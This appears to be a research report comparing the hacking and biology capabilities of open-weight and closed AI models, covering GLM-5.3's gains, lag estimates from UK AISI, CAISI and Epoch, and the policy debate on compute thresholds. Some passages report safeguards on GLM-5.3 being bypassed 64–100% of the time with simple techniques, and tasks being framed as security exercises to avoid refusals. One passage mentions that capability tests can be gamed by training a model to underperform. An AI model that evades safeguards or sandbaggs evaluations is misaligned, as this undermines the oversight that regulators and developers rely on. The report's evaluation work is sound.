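| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Working exploits, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | Working exploits, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |
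| Terminal Bench 3.0 | General work at a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% |

Among the hacking tests, scores rose least on CyberGym, but a score of 77% cannot double. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, allow a fairer comparison. GLM-5.3's odds of success were 1.6 times GLM-5.2's on CyberGym and roughly four times on ExploitGym, so the newer model did improve more at building exploits than at triggering flaws. Even so, it solved only 15% of the ExploitGym tasks in six hours.

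The jump on Terminal Bench 3.0 suggests that part of this improvement comes from getting better at long technical tasks in general and has little to do with security. Such a gain should carry over to exploits, because building one is long, fiddly work at a command line, with many failed attempts.

#### What Z.ai changed

The post-training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai applied the training method it had used for GLM-5.2 to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Its developers couldn't build enough of these themselves, so they had AI agents build some. They also split the records of long attempts into segments, which let the model learn from long tasks. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai reports that engineering changes made its reinforcement learning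 more than 2.3 times as fast.

Axios reported that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and DeepLearning.AI also describes tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws. Z.ai's heading for the hacking gains, "Emergent Cyber Capability", is therefore only partly right. The company says the gains came faster than it expected, and the surprise seems to have been how far the skill extended from finding flaws to exploiting them.

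The comparison between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 measures how much one developer improved an existing base model with further training, some of it aimed at security. It does not give an average rate of progress for all models, and another developer's two-month update might add nothing to hacking skill. Because the two models have the same parameter count and were released only two months apart, it is hard to predict the difference in their capability from the size and date on a download page.

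GLM-5.3's stored knowledge seems to have improved less. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools allowed, rose by about eight points. DeepLearning.AI notes that the model does less well on general knowledge than on coding and agent work, and puts its accuracy on a test of factual recall at 34%, well below other top models. This fits the idea that models learn most of their facts in pretraining, which Z.ai didn't repeat.

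#### How far to trust the comparison

Z.ai describes in detail how it ran GLM-5.3 on the hacking tests but doesn't say how it obtained the scores for GLM-5.2. If the older model had a weaker set-up, some of the gain would come from the set-up rather than the model. One of the older scores has outside support. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by the British and American government testing bodies (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, the same as Z.ai's figure after rounding. Its score for Kimi K3, 32%, also matches the one in Z.ai's table. However, Z.ai may have taken both numbers from a public source and run only its new model itself.

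ExploitGym's time limits favour models that generate text quickly. Z.ai scaled the time for each model by its typical speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In two hours of uninterrupted generation, GLM-5.3 could therefore write about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 only 288,000, so the test is a poor way to compare them. Speed matters less when comparing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share an architecture and should run at similar speeds on similar hardware. GLM-5.3 also solved far more tasks in two hours than GLM-5.2 did in six, so a modest difference in speed couldn't explain the gap.

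A newer model of the same size may also score higher partly because it uses more computation per task. DeepLearning.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 points on an independent index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis, seven more than GLM-5.2, but it cost $0.68 per task, compared with $0.44 for GLM-5.2. If the two models cost about the same per token, GLM-5.3 used about 50% more tokens per task.

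GLM-5.3 also beat Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which has no such time limit, by 54% to 32%. Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many parameters and came out only a month earlier.

### What outside testers found

The most direct independent check is an evaluation of GLM-5.3 that Japan's AI Safety Institute published on 30 October. The institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

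Other testers examined GLM-5.3 without also running GLM-5.2, so their results show how capable the new model is but not how much it improved. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had held that position in June before Kimi K3 overtook it in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, using an index of hacking tests from the research group Epoch AI.

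The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This way of counting is generous because a model that needs many attempts still gets full credit. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average on the cyber range in the joint British and American assessment, but the two results can't be compared because the scenarios differ.

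Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. They compare this skill to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to a limited group. They also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models, a contrast in which Anthropic has a commercial interest.

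Epoch AI's experience supports the finding about safeguards. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 for attacks on the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They ran the model through several providers, including Z.ai, and encountered no refusals or blocks, though they presented the task as a security exercise.

Their experiment concerned the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. The team gave the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out and allowed it up to 48 hours. GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page would have been enough to expose files on a user's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The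 attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a flaw that was not yet public. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

This is stronger evidence of real-world ability than a benchmark score, because the target was current software that millions of people use. However, the $1,000 was only part of the project's total cost of more than $100,000, which included preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to do some of that work too. The team spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser without success. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into that failure, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded.

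### What this means for rules based on size or compute

Governments have mostly tried to manage AI risk by regulating computing power, through training thresholds such as the EU's 10^25 operations and export controls on advanced chips. Puri's main argument is that these rules will miss more and more of the danger if capability keeps moving into smaller models.

Puri estimated how much computing power it would take to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns on the scale of historical cases, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Much of the estimated range for every campaign fell within the capacity of a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Mac. Ten of the older chips would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri puts their second-hand price in the thousands of dollars. The estimates assume that models this small are good enough for the job,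 which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved. None of the campaigns involved breaking into a network or developing a weapon, so the estimates provide little evidence about the most serious kinds of dual-use capability.

Puri argues that lowering the limits would not solve the problem. Puri also measured ordinary workloads, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, and each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate research and business.

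That part of the argument concerns the computing power needed to run a model, which is what chip controls restrict. The EU threshold counts training compute, and small models rarely come near it. From C ≈ 6 × P × D, a dense model with 30 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations only after

10^25 / (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 56 trillion tokens

This is about one and a half times the 36 trillion tokens used to train one of the models in the European Commission's examples. Even GLM-5.3 might fall below the threshold. It has 40 billion active parameters, so it would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Pretraining on the 20 trillion tokens assumed earlier for comparing models would take 4.8 × 10^24 operations, about half the threshold. Post-training adds to the total, but Z.ai gives no compute figure for it in the model card. A rule based on parameter count would treat GLM-5.2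 and GLM-5.3 the same because they are the same size.

Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that a threshold is only a first filter. A regulator can calculate training compute cheaply, often before a model is finished, whereas capability tests are expensive and need the model itself. They argue that regulators should use the threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to decide what the developer has to do. It matters little if the filter catches some harmless models, because testing can clear them. EU law partly follows this approach by letting developers contest the classification.

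This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger, but a weaker one to Puri's complaint, which is about the models that the filter lets through. A compute filter works best for capabilities that no model has had before, because these tend to appear first in models trained with a great deal of compute. Once other developers learn how to produce the same capability, the filter catches fewer of the models that have it. If the densing law holds, then a year after a model just above the threshold comes out, one with a tenth of the parameters could match it. Trained on the same amount of text, the smaller model would need a tenth of the compute, which would put it well below the threshold.

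The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since both want capability tests. Puri wants them to complement compute rules, and admits that they take expertise, go out of date quickly and can be gamed by a developer who trains a model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler want them mainly for models above the threshold. In practice, the two sides disagree about which smaller models should be tested and who should pay for it. The European Commission can act on a model below the threshold only once it knows what the model can do, and it can't test everything on Hugging Face. Judging by GLM-5.3, one place to start is any model that already scored well and has since had a substantial new round of post-training.

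## How far do the best open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability?

Open-weight models improve quickly, but most estimates from 2026 still put the best ones four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. During this gap, defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

### How to calculate a lag

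The calculation starts from the open-weight model's score. The tester finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well and subtracts the dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, has two different lags. On short hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released on 5 February. The two dates are 131 days apart, and an average month has 30.4 days, so the lag is

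131 / 30.4 ≈ 4.3 months

On long attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025. That was 204 days before GLM-5.2, so the lag is

204 / 30.4 ≈ 6.7 months

Comparing an open-weight model with a recent closed one understates the lag if an older closed model would have scored just as well. This error is easy to make because testers seldom run every old model on a new test.

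The measured lag also depends on the date it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability and counts an open-weight model from the day its weights become public. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so estimates of the current lag will usually be larger than estimates of the lag when the best open-weight model was released.

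### The British study of July 2026

The two GLM-5.2 comparisons come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in July 2026. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. The institute sorted them by the experience a person would typically need:

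| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The match at the expert level is rough, though, because that level has only eight tasks, each worth 12.5 percentage points. V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When the institute repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

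The other part used cyber ranges, mainly one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate zones. The full attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then made no further progress, which left it level with Opus 4.5.

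On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking, so its lag there must be more than seven months. The institute's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

The longer lag on the range is consistent with the idea that small disadvantages at each step add up. But the institute notes that one can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. It also treats the range results as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

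#### What the attempts cost

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full 100-million-token run on the range cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although the institute ran the open-weight models through other providers.

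Models with the same token limit can therefore cost very different amounts to run. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the range about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help if V4-Pro fails at random, since only one has to succeed, but they help much less if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Kimi K3 against the best American models

CAISI, the American counterpart of the British institute, reached the same result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. CAISI combined several hacking benchmarks into one ability score, using a statistical method called item response theory. The method estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model, so it can compare models that attempted different tasks. On CAISI's scale, 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten:

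odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

On this scale, a model has even odds of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and ten-to-one odds when its ability is 400 points higher. GLM-5.2's ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which again gives a lag of 4.3 months.

The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was well behind the newest closed models. On ExploitBench, it scored 21%, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026. On 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%.

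Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. The joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment compares it with the most capable American models of the time but gives no lag in months. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while those models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The gap was widest at the last stage of an exploit, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. Its 32% came entirely from earlier stages, such as making the program crash.

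On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so Kimi K3 completed a smaller share of the work than its step count suggests.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten runs. No model had done so before April, when Mythos Preview managed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The first success by an open-weight model came only about three months after the first by a closed one. That comparison ignores reliability, because by July the best closed models were completing the attack in six or seven of ten runs.

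The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2 had. Neither model fully solved any task in the firm's hardest set.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

In July the British institute had warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Its next comparison gave an answer. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, sets Moonshot's newest model beside a closed model that Anthropic released in June. The institute built three new ranges for it, with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the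 detailed results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps, starting inside the network) | Completed 3 of 10 runs; step 20 on average | Completed 2 of 10 runs; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced (starting outside) | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Completed none; reached step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy (no planted route) | Completed none of 12 runs | Completed none of 12 runs |

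Doing Life is a small company network that follows standard security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weak login methods disabled. Both models bypassed the antivirus software. In the advanced version, the attacker has no password and can reach only a vulnerable public website. The machines also have current security fixes, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Faisal reports that each successful Kimi run cost about $42.

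Zero Energy is the hardest range because its designers did not build in a weakness, and a security review had found no way to break in. Both models failed it, so it provides little evidence about which is better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed, which shows how much the best closed models had improved since June.

Ten runs are too few to show that two models are equal. A model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and the institute acknowledges it can't rule out modest differences. The similar average steps make a large difference less likely. The institute also didn't run separate tests of exploit building, where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind in July.

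Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed on 4 November, about five months after Mythos 5. Treating either gap as the lag assumes that Mythos 5 was the earliest closed model able to do so well. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the same ranges, the lag would be six to seven months.

The result is more striking because Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Either the reduction had little effect on this kind of attack, or the model would have done even better without it.

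### Epoch AI's hacking index

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests in October 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

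This lag looks longer than the British estimate mostly because of the date it is counted from. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, dates the hacking estimate to 16 October. That was 7.4 months after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and 5.8 months after it released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so a lag of six to seven months fits a count back from 16 October. But Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 5.8 months after GPT-5.4 and 4.2 months after GPT-5.5, which is within the British range.

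### What a lag means in task length

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, provides a way to measure how much less an open-weight model can do than a closed one, which the delay in months doesn't show. It measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) explains the method, which the AI evaluation organisation METR first developed for other kinds of task. A researcher estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on all the tasks, and fits a curve that links the model's success rate to human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves nearly every five-minute task, half of the three-hour ones and hardly any that take two days, its horizon is three hours.

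Lyptus estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* identifies the model behind that estimate as GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026. Lyptus used 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. It found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex reaching about three hours.

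The lag and the doubling time happen to be the same number. If the frontier doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon of

closed horizon × 2^(−L/D)

L and D are both 5.7, so this is 2^(−1), or one half. GLM-5 could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could, for example, tasks of roughly an hour and a half when the closed models could handle three-hour tasks.

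By the same formula, a four-month lag means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the best open-weight model can. A seven-month lag means 2.3 times as long, and the ten-month lag at the upper end of the 2025 estimates would mean 3.4 times. A steady lag keeps this ratio fixed only while the doubling time stays the same. If the length of tasks that closed models can handle began to double every four months, a lag of 5.7 months would mean tasks 2.7 times as long.

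The ratio is more useful than the hours, which depend heavily on the test set-up. In June 2025, Peters put the best models' horizon at six minutes. Lyptus's figure for models released eight months later is about thirty times that, but a doubling time of 5.7 months would less than triple the horizon over that period. Most of the difference must come from the tasks and test conditions. Even within the Lyptus study, raising the token limit fivefold lengthened GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a bigger difference than the one between open-weight and closed models.

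### Is the gap wider in hacking than in general ability?

The gap looks smaller on general benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for the year so far, or about 8 points on its index of general ability. The longer lag in hacking, six to seven months, suggests that open-weight developers have more trouble catching up there.

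The comparison exaggerates the difference because Epoch's general estimate can count an open-weight model as matching a closed one even when it is probably somewhat worse. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date whose leading closed model it matched. To test for a match, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and checked whether the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

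In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by less in hacking than in overall ability. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, on 11 December 2025, but its hacking lag was 4.3 months. CAISI describes coding, in which it includes both software engineering and hacking, as GLM-5.2's strength among open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the opposite pattern, with a lag of about two months in general ability on Raschka's count and about five months in hacking on the British ranges. Moonshot's attempt to reduce the model's hacking skill might explain some of the difference.

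Open-weight models don't seem to lag consistently further behind in hacking than in other skills. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, for example. The gap depends on which skills each developer has concentrated on.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap for a single model can vary from almost nothing to several months, depending on the tasks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. On the British range, the same model was nearly seven months behind. Both results can be right, because finding a flaw in source code is a much shorter task than breaking into a network and moving through it.

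The apparent lag can differ even between two tests of similar skills. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, also lists scores for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and the closed Claude Opus 4 scored 46.9%. Opus 4 was released only two and a half months earlier, so this test alone would suggest a very short lag. But on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real software, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

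A test that is too easy makes the lag look shorter, because once several models score close to the maximum, an open-weight model can appear to match a much more capable closed one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives an example from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them were nearly saturated, and harder tests later revealed a large difference in exploit-building. A test that is too hard has a similar effect, since two models that both score zero also look equal.

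Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open-weight models. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open-weight models work harder to raise scores on public ones. CAISI saw a similar pattern in software engineering. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking but was well behind it on a private software engineering test that CAISI had built.

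Other choices increase the measured lag. The British institute did not specially tune its set-up for GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, which it thinks made both look slightly weaker than they are. An attacker who spent weeks improving the prompts and tools around one downloaded model might get better results from it.

Unreleased closed models are the hardest problem to correct for. The lag is measured between release dates, but a laboratory may have a model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. In those cases, the gap between what closed developers have and what anyone can download is larger than any of these estimates. The British institute describes the lag as preparation time for those with access to the most capable closed systems, so defenders without access may have less time than the full lag. For example, a company without access to Mythos Preview could not start using it in April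 to find its own flaws.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The main evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from the British institute, which found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months, while the two in its July 2026 study trailed by four to seven. The institute chose its 70 short tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones, which makes this better evidence than two figures from different organisations. But the 2025 tests were internal, and the institute has published only the range. CAISI's scores for Kimi K2 Thinking offer some support, since the model trailed Opus 4 on both hacking tests and so lagged by more than five and a half months.

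There are enough estimates for 2026 to compare them. In the table, each lag ends on the date the open-weight model's weights were released, which changes the Epoch figure and adds about two weeks to the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Weights released | Model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Lyptus task lengths | 5.7 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short tasks | about 5 |
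| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, range | more than 7 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short tasks | 4.3 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined score | 4.3 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, range | 6.7 |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking index | 4.2–5.8 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI, new ranges | about 5 |

There is no clear trend within the year. The lag on ranges may have fallen from 6.7 months to about 5, but the institute used different ranges and closed models for each estimate, and a handful of runs is too few to confirm a difference that small. In December the institute concluded that the gap had broadly held. Epoch's general estimates don't suggest narrowing either, since they rose slightly from three months to four. Open-weight models probably caught up somewhat between 2025 and early 2026 and have since stayed about as far behind.

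These lags are for models far too large to run on a home computer. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lag by up to a year, but that estimate is for general ability and may not hold for hacking.

If open-weight models stay a constant distance behind closed models that are improving quickly, the hacking ability anyone can download also rises quickly. In June 2026 the best open-weight model stalled about a third of the way through a weakly defended network. In July an open-weight model got through the whole network once in ten tries, and by November anyone could download a model that sometimes broke into a network with antivirus software on every machine. Faisal reports that the British institute expects open-weight models to match the best current closed models during 2027. Those closed models include GPT-6 Astra, which can break into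 a network where a security review had found no way in.

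## Do size and date predict scores in biology and chemistry?

There is much less public evidence on biology and chemistry than on hacking. The available evidence suggests that size helps a model recall facts but is a weak predictor of how well it can troubleshoot an experiment. Newer models tend to score higher, but too few open-weight models from 2026 have published scores to measure how fast scores are rising.

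The shortage exists partly because testers keep many of the tests private. A question about dangerous biology can itself be sensitive, and published questions may leak into training data. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, built several of the leading tests, and *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists three of them as non-public. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that outsiders can clearly interpret only benchmark results, because benchmarks usually come with sample questions and developers disclose too little about other kinds of test. Governments have also published less on this subject. The UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 focused on hacking, as did the British estimates of how far open-weight models lag.

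The other reason is that biological harm depends on laboratory work, which a person usually has to do, whereas a model with a command line can carry out a cyberattack by itself. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the gap between AI's computing ability and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint. A test of the model alone doesn't measure this constraint.

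### OpenAI's comparison of August 2025

The fullest side-by-side comparison is now over a year old. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI compared it with three other open-weight models and with its own closed model o3. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe four main biology tests:

- **Tacit knowledge** is a multiple-choice test of unwritten laboratory know-how.
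- **Long-form answers** asks for written responses about biological threats, which another model grades against an expert rubric.
- **ProtocolQA** describes a published laboratory procedure with an error in it and the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. It comes from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tests. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of its questions to make them harder.
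- **TroubleshootingBench** works in a similar way but uses 52 procedures from scientists' own laboratory work that are not available online.

The study shows most of its scores only in charts, so the percentages below come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary. The gpt-oss row is for a version that no longer refuses questions, because the released version refused the long-form ones and scored zero.

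| Model | Total parameters (active) | Tacit knowledge | Long-form answers | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 235 billion (22 billion) | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5 billion) | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
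| o3 (closed, with web access) | not disclosed | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

A machine-written summary is a weak source, but these numbers fit the study's own description of its results with one exception. The study says a further-trained version of gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, while Papernotes lists it 1.2 points below. The study's sentence is probably wrong, because Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also reports a 1.2-point deficit, and OpenAI's model card names o3 as the best model on that test.

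#### How the models compare with people

How the models compare with experts depends heavily on the test. On tacit knowledge, all of them scored above 63%, the cutoff for the top fifth of the experts tested, but none reached 80%, the score from using the experts' most common answer to each question. On the long-form questions, every model in the table scored at least three times the expert estimate of about 20%.

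Experts scored higher than the models on both troubleshooting tests. On ProtocolQA, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%, three points above o3 and 18 points above the best open-weight model in the table. A more demanding expert baseline for ProtocolQA is 54%. On TroubleshootingBench, the score needed to reach the top fifth of 12 experts was 36.4%, and o3 scored about four points lower.

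A model can therefore answer questions about dangerous biology better than a typical expert but be worse than that expert at working out why an experiment failed. Troubleshooting is probably closer to what a struggling beginner would need.

#### Does parameter count put the models in order?

Only on tacit knowledge do the four open-weight models fall in order of size. A rank correlation shows how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For n models it is

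1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation between total parameters and score is 1.0 for tacit knowledge, 0.2 for the long-form answers and −0.4 for each of the troubleshooting tests. On ProtocolQA, for example, Kimi K2 ranks first for size and last for score, a difference of three places. The other models' ranks differ by one, zero and two places, so the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 14)/60 = −0.4.

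Even the perfect correlation is weak evidence. Four models have 24 possible orders, so any one test has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the size order by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of the four would match is

1 − (23/24)^4 ≈ 16%

Three of the four tacit-knowledge scores are also within two points of each other. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored 68.0 on this test, which would put it just ahead of the larger Qwen3 Thinking.

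Still, the pattern is consistent with stored facts depending on total parameters and troubleshooting depending more on training. Kimi K2 was the largest of the four models and the only one that did not reason at length before answering, though Moonshot released a reasoning version months later. Its size and lack of long reasoning could explain why it was best at recall but clearly worst on ProtocolQA. Active parameters don't explain the results any better, since gpt-oss has by far the fewest and came first on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues report that its lead there over the other open-weight models is statistically significant.

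SecureBio's own tests of the same models are also evidence against using size to predict scores. According to Papernotes, gpt-oss outscored DeepSeek R1-0528 on three of these tests, by about 5 points on human pathogens, 5 on molecular biology and 15 on very rare expert knowledge, with neither model using the web. It did so even though DeepSeek's model is nearly six times as large and OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data.

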